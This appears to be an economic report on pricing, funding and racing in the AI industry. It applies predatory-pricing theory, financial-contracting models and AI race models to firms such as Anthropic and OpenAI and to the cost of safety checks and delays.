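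Besanko and colleagues call the middle term the firm's advantage-building motive to charge less and the last term its advantage-denying motive. The two motives do not correspond exactly to honest competition and predation, because a firm that lowers its costs also makes its rival more likely to quit. Part of the advantage-building motive therefore depends on driving the rival out. The economists offer three definitions of a predatory incentive. The narrowest counts only the gains from a higher chance of exit, and the broadest counts both motives in full.

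To decide whether the device maker's $8 price was predatory, a judge has to know how far the firm expected its costs to fall when it chose the price. Suppose the price drives its only rival out, and in the second year the firm charges $14 and sells 250 devices. If its cost has fallen to $5, the $8 price would have been worth charging even if the rival had stayed, so it was not predatory by Sweeting's definition. Now suppose its cost had fallen only to $8. With the rival still there and the market price at $10, the second year's profit of $600 would only have cancelled the first year's loss, and charging $12 would have been better. With the rival gone, the firm makes $900 overall, so the same $8 price was predatory.

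Besanko and colleagues solved their model for a wide range of costs and demand, and found that predation-like behaviour was common. Often the same costs and demand could produce either a price war or mild competition, depending on what the firms expected. If they expected a price war to leave one survivor, they cut prices enough to bring about that outcome. In AI, a widespread belief that one or two firms will take most of the market could help cause such a war, whether or not the belief was initially sound.

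The economists also tested what would happen if firms had to ignore predatory incentives. Under the broadest definition of those incentives, prices and concentration were lower in the long run, but buyers in the short run lost much of the benefit of the low prices that firms had offered while competing for the market.

### Venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein argue that investors in a predatory firm can recover their money from other investors, whereas McGee assumed that the firm must recover its losses from customers.

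In their account, venture capitalists give a start-up enough cash to sell below cost, undercut its rivals and take a large share of the market. The early investors, and often the founders, then sell their shares to people who believe the company will be able to raise its prices. At that point the scheme has worked for the early investors, even if the company never raises its prices.

Suppose an investor pays $100 million for a tenth of a start-up. The start-up grows for five years by selling below cost, until the market values it at $20 billion and the investor sells its stake, by then 5%, for $1 billion. The purchase could be rational for the buyers, since even a one-in-ten chance of a $300 billion monopoly would justify that valuation.

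Venture funds are well suited to this strategy. A fund typically lasts ten years, which leaves five or six years between buying a stake and selling it. One or two huge successes have to pay for all the failures, so fund managers care much more about how large a company could become than about the risk that it fails. And because start-ups publish no accounts, rivals can't easily tell whether a low price reflects low costs or a subsidy.

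WeWork, which leased office buildings and rented out desks in them, is the clearest of their examples. It opened next to smaller competitors and offered their tenants very cheap deals. When the founder of NextSpace, one of those competitors, sought money to fight back, venture capitalists asked him why they shouldn't back WeWork instead. WeWork lost $1.69 billion in 2018, and its share sale collapsed in 2019 after it published its accounts. SoftBank, a late investor, lost most of the more than $20 billion it had invested or lent. Benchmark, an early investor, had already sold shares for $315.5 million, about 15 times what it paid. Benchmark did even better with its stake in the ride-hailing company Uber, which Wansley called "one of the best investments in history", according to Fortune (2023).

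Wansley and Weinstein respond to the objection that late investors should have learned from such losses and stopped buying. They argue that the failures look inevitable only in hindsight, and that a small chance of monopoly profit can justify a high price. They concede that the strategy may depend on easy money of the kind available in the late 2010s.

Another objection is that start-ups have innocent reasons to charge little, such as testing a product or attracting their first users. In "Venture Predation", Wansley and Weinstein reply that WeWork, Uber and the scooter company Bird aimed their low prices at particular rivals and kept them up for years, or about sixteen months in Bird's case. That is a reasonable test but not a decisive one, because a firm with a long learning curve might do the same. They concede that other kinds of investor could also fund predation, but think venture capitalists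 are more likely to do so because venture capitalists are used to large losses and closely involved in running their companies.

Bird is a difficult case for the theory. It covered pavements with cheap scooters, but rivals with their own venture money did the same, and Bird never drove them out. Its founder still sold $44 million of shares while investors were optimistic. Insiders can therefore profit from failed attempts at predation, but it is unclear whether investors as a group will keep funding them once every competitor has rich backers.

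For safety, when an investor sells their stake matters more than whether the pricing is called penetration or predatory. An investor who plans to sell within six years has little reason to worry about harm the product may do in year eight, unless the next buyers of the stake are already worried about it.

### What a query costs and what it sells for

Applying these tests to AI means separating the cost of serving queries, or requests to a model, from the cost of training the model. In Areeda and Turner's terms, serving is a variable cost because each query uses chips and electricity, but training is not, since it costs the same for any number of users.

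In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* described AI companies as losing money on every complex query, with cheap consumer subscriptions among the most heavily subsidised products. Anthropic's accounts later showed that, at least on average, it charged customers far more than it spent on computing to serve them. By Kahn's figures, that computing cost $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 and left the company with 85% of its revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives the same figure.

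The margin shrinks quickly as more costs are included. The middle rows below are based on Sacra's comparison of Anthropic's revenue with its total spending on computing and infrastructure.

| Costs counted | Period in 2026 | Left from each dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing to serve customers | First half | 85 cents |
| All computing and infrastructure | Second quarter | 52 cents |
| All computing and infrastructure | Third quarter | 42 cents |
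| All operating costs | Second quarter | 8 cents |
| All operating costs | Third quarter | −3 cents |

Before Anthropic published its accounts, PitchBook (2026) estimated the company's second-quarter gross margin at about 44%. Gross margin is normally the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, but this estimate is much closer to the share left after all computing costs.

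On average, then, Anthropic sells well above variable cost, and a lawsuit under *Brooke Group* would struggle to meet the first requirement. A plaintiff might argue that training costs should count, because a firm that stopped training would soon have little to sell. Some courts and economists favour broader measures of cost.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this choice. An AI model costs $3 billion to train and sells for six months, bringing in $1 billion a month and costing $150 million a month to serve. It earns $5.1 billion after serving costs, which is more than its training cost. If a price war halves the price and usage stays the same, it earns only $2.1 billion after serving costs, and the firm loses $900 million. The price is still more than three times the cost of serving, so an AI firm can lose a great deal of money at prices that Areeda and Turner would have called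 lawful.

Averages also hide differences between customers. Someone on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another query. Suppose nine subscribers each pay $20 and cost $4 to serve, while a tenth subscriber pays $20 and costs $100. The firm loses $80 on the tenth subscriber but still makes $64 across all ten. Axios may well be right about heavy users even if subscriptions as a whole make money.

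Anthropic's subscriptions probably cover the cost of serving them. Sacra reports that about 40 million smaller customers brought in 26% of revenue in the year to September, or roughly $19 a month each. Serving all customers cost only about 15% of revenue in the first half, so the smaller customers would have paid more than they cost even if they had accounted for all of that spending. They include small businesses as well as subscribers, so this doesn't quite settle the matter for subscriptions alone.

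OpenAI is harder to judge because it has published no such accounts. Axios adds that Microsoft reportedly supplies it with computing at below-market rates. If so, OpenAI's price could be above its own costs but below the market value of the computing, and part of the subsidy would appear in Microsoft's accounts.

The price cuts of 2026 look more like ordinary competition than an attempt to drive rivals out of the market. In June OpenAI was considering cutting the price of tokens, the units of text AI firms charge for, if Anthropic cut its prices too, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). The same week Google lowered its cheapest paid plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month. Sherwood News' *Welcome to the OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google price wars* called this a sign that AI models were becoming a commodity. High margins over serving costs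 encourage such cuts because, once a firm has paid for training, it gains from any extra customer who pays more than it costs to serve them.

McGee's arguments apply only partly to AI. A large AI firm that sells three times as much as a small one doesn't necessarily lose three times as much, because most of its loss comes from training. A rival also can't easily shut down and return later, because its models would be out of date. Both points make predation more practical than it was in oil. But recouping the losses still looks difficult, because the leading firms all have enormous backing and businesses can run open-weight models themselves.

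Buyers are also getting more careful, and no company could yet safely raise prices in this market. Schneider Electric's AI chief said in *AI’s free-for-all era may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) that his company often uses "relatively cheap models". ChatGPT's share of the consumer assistant market fell to 46.4% by the end of May, against 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Claude.

Wansley and Weinstein would let a court infer likely recoupment from investors' willingness to keep funding losses, if other facts also pointed to predation. But investors may be expecting growth instead. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required gross margins of 40% to 50%, about what it estimated the company already had, and 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. That forecast may be too optimistic, but it doesn't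 depend on higher prices.

OpenAI resembles a venture predator more closely, because new investors have to cover its losses. But Wansley and Weinstein describe venture predators as firms that avoid the hard work of developing something better, and they name AI among the technologies that investors should have funded instead. The evidence fits penetration pricing, in a market where every firm is trying it, better than it fits predation.

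### Who pays for a safety check?

Some safety work costs money every time someone uses a model. For example, a program may check each request and block dangerous ones, or a second model may monitor what an AI agent does. A common worry is that a firm already selling below cost can't pass these costs on to its customers.

A firm that sells below cost has the same reason as any other business to raise its price when its costs go up. For the device maker, later savings brought the real cost of an extra sale down to $4, so an inspection that adds $1 to each device raises that cost to $5. The obstacle to raising the price is a rival that doesn't inspect. When a customer leaves for that rival, the firm also loses the $6 of future savings, so a firm that is selling for growth loses more from each departure than its accounts show. The worry is therefore justified when one firm adds a check alone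 in a contested market.

How much this matters depends on the cost of the check, and a well-designed one can be cheap. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, reported that programs that screened requests and answers for help with weapons added 23.7% to the computing cost of serving. By early 2026 the company had a version that added about 1%. The older system would have added about $570 million to Anthropic's serving costs in the first half of 2026, and the newer one $24 million. Price cuts and discounts cost the company about as much in the third quarter alone as the older system would have in those six months, so it can evidently bear costs of this size when it expects them to win customers.

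Thinner margins would change that. The table shows how gross profit changes when a check adds 10% to the cost of serving and the price stays the same.

| Serving cost per dollar of sales | Gross profit without the check | Gross profit with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cents | 85 cents | 83.5 cents |
| 60 cents | 40 cents | 34 cents |
| 95 cents | 5 cents | −4.5 cents |
| 120 cents | −20 cents | −32 cents |

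At Anthropic's average margin the check costs about 2% of gross profit, and at 60 cents it costs 15%. A long price war would push firms down this table, and a check that managers now approve without much thought would become a serious budget item. Investors would notice too, since PitchBook estimated that a gross margin below 35% would cut Anthropic's fair value by 70% to 81%. But even the older screening system would have cost only about 3.5% of revenue, which is not enough to push the margin from 44% to 35% by itself.

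Buyers might, however, pay more for a model they can trust. Nolan reports that measurably more people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon in February. This is evidence that reputation matters to consumers, but they were objecting to OpenAI's choice of customer rather than to a faulty product, and uninstalling a free app doesn't show that they would pay extra for a safer one. Schneider Electric's preference for cheap models suggests that buyers may not pay more, though a company can reasonably use a cheap model for routine work and still insist on a reliable one where mistakes are expensive.

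Businesses have good reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves. A bank cares whether an AI agent leaks its files or sends money to the wrong account, so a supplier that prevents this can charge for it. But the bank gains almost nothing from a check that stops a stranger from using the same model to design a weapon. It may find the product slightly worse, because such checks sometimes block harmless requests.

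Customers are likely to pay for a good deal of reliability but very little protection for other people. A firm that wants to protect others must cover the cost from its own margin, unless its rivals have to run the same checks. In that case, all the firms could raise their prices until customers switched to open-weight models, which they can run without any checks.

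## How dependence on the next funding round penalises delay

In a price war, a firm with more money can wait for a poorer one to run out. Suppose two firms each lose $1 billion a month, and one has $30 billion while the other has $10 billion. The poorer firm must quit after ten months, leaving its rival with the whole market. If both foresee this, the poorer firm may leave at once or never enter. Economists call this the long-purse or deep-pocket argument, and usually trace it to a 1966 article by Lester Telser.

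An obvious objection is that a sound firm could borrow. If the poorer firm would make good profits after the price war, an investor would gain by lending it enough to survive, and the richer firm, expecting this, would not start the war. McGee made the same point in arguing that predatory pricing seldom pays. The objection matters for safety too, because if investors always kept sound firms alive, an AI firm could hold back a model for three months, report a poor quarter and still raise its next round.

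### Why investors may abandon a sound firm

*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why investors might let a sound firm fail. Investors don't know how much a business has really earned, as its managers do. The managers can shift costs between years or spend profits on themselves, and a court would struggle to establish the true figure. An investor therefore can't rely on a contract that simply promises a share of the profit.

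Bougheas and Thananittayaudom (2005), in *Financial Predation by the ‘Weak’*, set out a two-period version of the problem, which a hypothetical start-up can illustrate. Each year, the start-up needs $5 million from an investor and has a 60% chance of a $100 million profit and a 40% chance of none. Only the founders know which has happened. If the business lasted only one year, the founders would always report no profit and keep the money, so nobody would invest.

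A second year changes this, because the founders expect to earn $60 million from it. The investor can refuse to fund it unless they hand over, say, $50 million after the first year. If the first year goes well, they will pay, because they expect to earn more than that from the second. After the second year the investor has no more funding to withhold and collects nothing, so its whole return comes from the payment after the first year.

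The threat works only if the investor carries it out. After a bad first year, it must refuse another $5 million to a business that could expect to earn $60 million with the money. If the investor relented, the founders would report a bad year every time. A firm can therefore lose its funding even though everyone knows it is sound.

A richer rival can exploit this by causing the bad year itself. Call the difference between the firm's chance of new money after a good result and after a bad one the refinancing gap. A price war then pays when

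refinancing gap × rise in the chance of a bad result × rival's gain from the firm's exit > cost of the price war

Suppose a price war would cost the rival $10 million and raise the start-up's chance of a bad first year by 40 percentage points, and the rival would gain $50 million if the start-up closed. If the investor always funds the start-up after a good year and never after a bad one, the price war raises the chance of closure by 40 points, so the rival's expected gain is $20 million, twice the cost. The investor can deter the war by sometimes funding the start-up after a bad year, but the founders then have less to fear from falsely reporting a bad year and will hand over less money after a good one.

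| Chance of new money after a bad year | Refinancing gap | Most the founders will pay after a good year | Investor's expected profit, with no price war | Rival's expected gain from a price war, before its $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 points | $60 million | $28 million | $20 million |
| 40% | 60 points | $36 million | $12.8 million | $12 million |
| 60% | 40 points | $24 million | $5.2 million | $8 million |
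| 100% | 0 points | $0 | −$10 million | $0 |

The war is no longer profitable once the gap falls below 50 points. At that point the investor expects to make about $9 million instead of $28 million. An investor who promised to fund the start-up whatever happened would remove the threat entirely but never get any money back. Bolton and Scharfstein conclude that the best contract accepts some loss of discipline to make predation less attractive.

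Chan, Fung and Lu (2013), in *Predation Due to Bargaining Power Difference in Financial Contracting*, describe two ways to narrow the gap. An investor using a deep-pocket strategy funds the firm more often after bad results, as in the table, while one using a shallow-pocket strategy funds it less often after good results, so a rival gains less by spoiling them. Investors in their model prefer the shallow-pocket strategy. The start-up's investor would too, because the second year only costs it money. At a 40-point gap, it would expect $8.2 million from the shallow-pocket strategy, rather than $5.2 million from the deep-pocket one. A dangerous rival can therefore make a firm less likely to be funded even after good results.

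Either approach deters a rival only if the rival expects the investor to stick to it. Chan and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Christopher Snyder in which the investor and the firm can rewrite their contract after a price war has begun but before they know the year's result. This makes price wars more likely, because the original terms no longer bind either of them. An AI firm's next round may also come from different investors, who never promised to be lenient.

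In Bougheas and Thananittayaudom's model, even a market leader can lose its funding because of a smaller rival, if the leader depends on an investor and the rival has its own cash. In Chan and colleagues' model, both firms need outside money, and the one with more bargaining power over its investors can still prey on the other.

### Evidence from cable television and supermarkets

A case from Sacramento, California, in the late 1980s closely fits the theory. *Predatory Pricing*, which Bolton wrote with Joseph Brodley and Michael Riordan, describes a newcomer that borrowed $6 million to challenge the city's cable television monopoly. The newcomer laid cables past 5,000 homes in one district and planned to use bank loans to reach the rest of a 400,000-home market. The monopoly responded by offering some residents of that district basic service for $1 a month and giving free colour televisions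 to people who had signed up with the newcomer.

The newcomer needed about 1,250 to 1,500 homes to break even, but it connected 170 and stopped expanding after eight months. The monopoly had spent about $1 million and, by its own estimate, avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. The newcomer sued and received $12 million in a settlement, so on those figures the monopoly still saved more than it spent within a year. In an internal memo, the monopoly wrote of sending a message to the newcomer's bankers.

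Much of this account comes from the newcomer's lawyer and expert witness, and because the case was settled, no court decided why the newcomer gave up. The newcomer's owners were rich property developers who could have put in more of their own money but chose not to. But the theory also predicts their reluctance, since they had no experience of cable television and little to judge the business by except its early results.

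*Predatory Pricing* lists five conditions for this kind of predation. The table applies them to Sacramento and to OpenAI, with Google as the possible predator.

| Condition | Sacramento newcomer | OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It needs outside money | Yes, to reach 99% of the market | Yes, its adjusted loss exceeds its revenue |
| New money depends on early results | Yes, banks would look at the first district | Probably |
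| A rival can damage those results enough to threaten its funding | Yes | Unclear, since revenue grew by about 50% in a quarter despite price cuts |
| The rival knows this | Yes, from its internal memos | Yes, the press reports OpenAI's losses |
| The rival can pay for the fight | Yes, from monopoly profits | Largely, though Google is raising money too |

Even if Google's price cuts are ordinary competition, they can do the same damage to the revenue that OpenAI's investors see.

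A firm's vulnerability also depends on how often it must raise money. The Sacramento newcomer later returned with a microwave service that needed only one transmitter. *Predatory Pricing* suggests that this service was harder to attack, because once the owners had paid for the transmitter they had good reason to carry on. A cable company, by contrast, had to raise new money for each district. OpenAI is more like the cable company, since it needs new money to train and run each generation of models.

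Supermarkets provide broader evidence. Between 1985 and 1988, nineteen of the fifty largest US chains went through leveraged buyouts, in which the buyers pay for a company mostly with borrowed money that the company must then repay. Many of these buyouts followed takeover battles that began when the Haft family tried to buy a national chain. Safeway's managers organised a $5.3 billion buyout to prevent a Haft takeover. The chains' debts therefore had little to do with competition in any particular city, which makes the episode something like a natural experiment.

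Chevalier (1995), in *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, found that the share prices of a supermarket chain's local rivals rose when the chain announced a buyout. Investors evidently expected a heavily indebted chain to be a weaker competitor. She also found, across 85 metropolitan areas from 1985 to 1991, that rival chains were more likely to enter or expand where a larger share of the existing stores had gone through buyouts. In Ellison's (2022) lecture slides, *Strategic Investment*, the evidence for expansion by existing rivals is weaker than that for entry by new ones.

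In a companion study of prices, Chevalier found that by 1992 the indebted chains typically charged 2% to 3% more than their rivals. Prices usually rose after a buyout in cities without a dominant low-debt chain. In cities with one, prices usually fell, and those price cuts were associated with more closures of the indebted chains' stores.

That last result fits Bolton and Scharfstein's theory best, because prices fell where a financially strong rival had the most to gain from a weak one's exit. It doesn't prove that the strong chains intended to drive the others out, since the strong chains may have been more efficient, or the indebted chains may have been closing their worst stores anyway. Still, the studies support the more modest claim that competitors notice financial weakness and act on it.

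The indebted chains raised prices because they needed cash soon, even if customers gradually went elsewhere. Chevalier and Scharfstein found that the most financially constrained supermarket chains also raised prices relative to the others during recessions. An AI firm under financial pressure may instead cut prices, because its investors watch growth more closely than profit. What a firm sacrifices depends on how its backers judge it, and a delay for safety does little for growth or profit in the short run.

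### What a delay costs a firm that needs money

Bolton and Scharfstein wrote about price wars, and the extension of their model to safety delays is this report's own. A costly delay can make a firm's results look bad in much the same way as a rival's price war, except that the firm brings it on itself. The expected cost is

rise in the chance of a bad result × refinancing gap × value the firm loses if it can't raise the money

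Suppose a three-month delay raises the chance of a bad result by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that investors will fund the next round 90% of the time after a good result and 30% of the time after a bad one, a gap of 60 points. Without that money, the firm would lose $300 billion of future value. The expected cost of the delay is then 0.10 × 0.60 × $300 billion, or $18 billion, on top of any sales lost in those three months.

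The $300 billion is only about a quarter of the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November, since a firm that failed to raise money could still sell itself or continue on a smaller scale. The $18 billion partly overlaps with the earlier estimate that a delay could cost investors $33 billion by reducing the firm's chance of winning the market, because running out of money is one way to lose. Adding the two figures would therefore overstate the cost.

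The cost varies a great deal with the firm's finances and the timing of the delay.

| When the firm delays | Rise in the chance of a bad result | Refinancing gap | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before a funding round | 10 points | 60 points | $18 billion |
| Just after a round, with a year to recover before the next | 2 points | 60 points | $3.6 billion |
| With several years of cash in hand | 10 points | 5 points | $1.5 billion |

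These inputs are invented, but outsiders could test the prediction they lead to. If funding pressure matters, firms that depend on investors should delay models more readily just after raising money than just before. Anthropic's position since its November share sale is closest to the bottom row, and OpenAI's is closest to the top. If Anthropic is no more willing to delay now than it was before the sale, fear of losing ground to rivals probably explains its behaviour better than fear of running out of money.

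Investors who are patient about progress as well as profit have a small refinancing gap, because they will fund a firm even after a slow quarter. They reduce the funding penalty for safety delays, but they are equally willing to fund a firm that is slow because its managers are wasting money.

Investors could try to avoid this by promising to excuse only delays made for safety. But outsiders can seldom tell why a model is late, so managers could blame safety for a training run that went badly. *Predatory Pricing* similarly explains that lenders don't excuse payments missed because of a price war, since they often can't tell what caused a missed payment and proving it in court would be slow and uncertain. Independent evaluators would make the promise more practical if they could confirm that the firm had found a real problem in a finished model.

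A firm also cannot always count on its existing backers to rescue it. Venture funds know their companies well, but *Predatory Pricing* notes that they usually limit how much they put into any one company and spread their money widely. These limits protect the fund's own investors, but they also mean that the backers best able to recognise a sensible delay may have no more money to offer.

### What AI investors count as a good result

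Revenue growth seems to matter most. Pejic argues that fast growth can make up for large losses in the technology industry, but OpenAI's growth has not reassured him. Its third-quarter operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, and he asks why an investor would choose OpenAI without a heavy discount. A firm's results can therefore look bad next to a competitor's, even if they would have satisfied investors a year earlier.

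User numbers appear to matter less. Pejic thinks OpenAI was wrong to put consumers ahead of business customers. Model rankings probably matter mainly because they affect revenue, most of which seems to come from recent models.

A delay could show up in growth figures quickly. In the earlier illustration, a three-month delay sent $3.4 billion of Anthropic's sales to a rival. If that had happened in the third quarter, the company's revenue would have grown by about 17% instead of more than 45%. Some prospective shareholders were disappointed even with the actual growth.

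Before the share sale, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, according to Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*. In September the company was considering a valuation of around $2 trillion, but it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion after reporting slower growth and a return to an operating loss. Those reports may have lowered the price, but so may the general mood of the market, and we can't separate the two effects from the timing alone.

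Investors can also write their expectations into a contract. Venture capital contracts often release money in stages, known as tranches, when a company meets agreed targets. The terms of private funding rounds are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often AI investors set such targets or what the targets are.

The wording of a funding target could greatly affect how much a firm loses by delaying a launch. Suppose a contract releases $10 billion if a firm launches its next model by 30 June. Launching on 7 July could then cost the firm as much as launching in September, so managers would have a strong reason to skip the last week of testing. A revenue target for the whole year would penalise a short delay much less. A target that required the model to pass an independent safety test would reward the firm for taking longer if it needed the time to pass.

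Investors' reactions to talk of a slowdown also offer some evidence. When Amodei published his September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, and Randall reports that investors feared a slowdown across the industry. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares, so the fall mostly reflected worries about other companies, such as those selling chips and computing power to AI firms.

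Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, doubted that investors would necessarily hold such statements against the two firms. He thought they would object if the firms cancelled their share sales, stopped buying computing power or stopped training models. Anthropic raised $107 billion two months after the essay. Its investors were evidently willing to back a company whose chief executive wanted the industry to slow down, at least while the company kept growing.

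### When a delay could look like strength

Investors might sometimes take a delay as good news. Suppose a strong firm would lose $2 billion by delaying a model for three months, because most of its customers would wait. A weak firm would lose $10 billion, because its customers would leave and it might fail to raise its next round. If convincing investors of its strength is worth $5 billion to a firm, only the strong firm gains from delaying, so investors can reasonably treat the delay as a sign of confidence.

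Investors can't distinguish a strong firm from a weak one by delay alone if the weak firm's model isn't ready. The weak firm will be late anyway, so it loses nothing more by blaming safety testing. Investors need evidence that the model works, such as results from outside evaluators or a limited release to a few customers. They also need a reason to value caution, perhaps because they expect a serious accident to be expensive for the firm.

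Even a convincing signal can be dangerous to send. In Poitevin's (1989) *Financial Signalling and the "Deep-Pocket" Argument*, investors can't tell whether a newcomer is strong or weak. The strong newcomer shows its quality by taking on heavy debt, which gives the established firm a reason to start a price war and bankrupt it. An AI firm that delays a model to show its confidence takes a similar risk, because it gives up revenue while its rivals can cut prices or release something better. Anthropic has enough cash to survive such an attack. If OpenAI delayed a model while seeking another $20 billion, it would have much less protection, and investors would have more reason to suspect that the model was not good enough.

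## How racing and limited liability lower the safety a firm chooses

Even a firm with no money worries may choose too little safety. Its managers may fear that a less careful rival will beat them, and its shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a very large accident.

### A race that the least careful team can win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can make up for low capability by taking fewer precautions.

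The winning team's AI works with probability s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e. If it fails, there is a disaster and every team gets 0. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity", but in a commercial race it is how much a firm loses when a rival wins. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But with n equal teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

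s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and e and µ both equal to 1, s is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
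|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when they need to take risks to compete. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, so the danger is greater when the teams are close in capability.

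Extra teams usually raise the risk too. The exception is a race in which capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Investors' beliefs affect e, the cost of losing the race. If they expect one firm to take the whole market, e is close to 1. If they expect the runner-up to earn half as much as the winner, e is 0.5, and the two-team race becomes safer in every column of the table.

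The model greatly simplifies competition. Teams choose once, all at the same time, so they can't respond when a rival slows down. Real competitors may also be less calculating than the model's teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, describes an experimental two-player game in which players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. This is consistent with how weak teams behave in the model, though the players had much less at stake than a company's managers do.

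### Would more patient investors slow the race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to separate patience from the wish to win. In the paper, three AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable, from the point when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower lab has more time to learn how to make its models safe but is less likely to win a commercial prize.

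Gan calculates a hurdle for each lab, which is the reduction in danger that one more month of delay must bring before the lab will accept it. Danger here means the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the whole period. The hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly return investors require. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much a head start helps. In Gan's example, κ is 0.075, so a lab a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of winning the prize.

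The middle column below uses Gan's figures, with investors who require a return of 3% a year. The other two columns apply the same formula to perfectly patient investors and to investors who require 15%.

| Part of the hurdle, % a month | 0% a year | 3% a year | 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| The lab counts only a third of the danger it adds | 0 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
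| The lab's chance of the prize falls | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Hurdle for a lab in the race | 7.5 | 8.25 | 11.25 |
| Hurdle under a rule that binds every lab | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

Investor patience barely reduces the safety gain that a racing lab would need to justify a delay. Even investors willing to wait indefinitely for profits would refuse most delays, because they would still care about losing the race. If a common rule applied to all labs, the same investors would accept any delay that made the outcome safer.

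Gan assumed the size of the contest term rather than measuring it, choosing κ so that racing labs would put half their computing into capability research. The 7.5% is the value that produces that result. The level of danger is also an assumption, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
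| Three labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest between labs eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab must first take into account all the danger it creates, removing the contest eliminates only another 39%. The contest and the danger labs ignore multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, removing the contest eliminates 69% of the difference when done first and 20% when done second.

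A lab can't do much by slowing down alone. If one lab adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut capability research from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

Safety spending also reduces risk less when labs don't limit their speed. In Gan's model, when every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs race harder and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if they also agree on a pace. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for safety controls and audits, but it doesn't restrict how fast the companies develop AI.

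Each lab in Gan's model picks one pace and keeps to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily, and firms risk a disaster only when their AI models get ahead of it. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. At high levels, racing doesn't make sense for either firm.

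Here patience helps. A lower discount rate makes pacing possible in more cases and racing in fewer, presumably because a patient firm puts more value on the future profits that a disaster would end. The difference from Gan's result depends largely on whether a firm can respond to its rival. A firm has less to gain from speeding up if its rival would see this and do the same, and much more if it could win a lasting prize before anyone noticed.

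Fudenberg and Koh find that firms have more trouble pacing themselves when they can hide new capabilities until release. In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper from July 2026, they consider firms that can stop permanently. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may carry on until disaster is certain. But learning sooner doesn't always help, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

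*Racing to Ruin* is about knowing who has stopped, so it need not conflict with Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing who is ahead makes the race more dangerous. An inspector could in principle confirm that a firm had paused a training run without publishing how good its models were.

### What more money does to a race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's (2026) *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models how funding affects firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. More resources for each firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms can then invest in both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources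 increase the risk.

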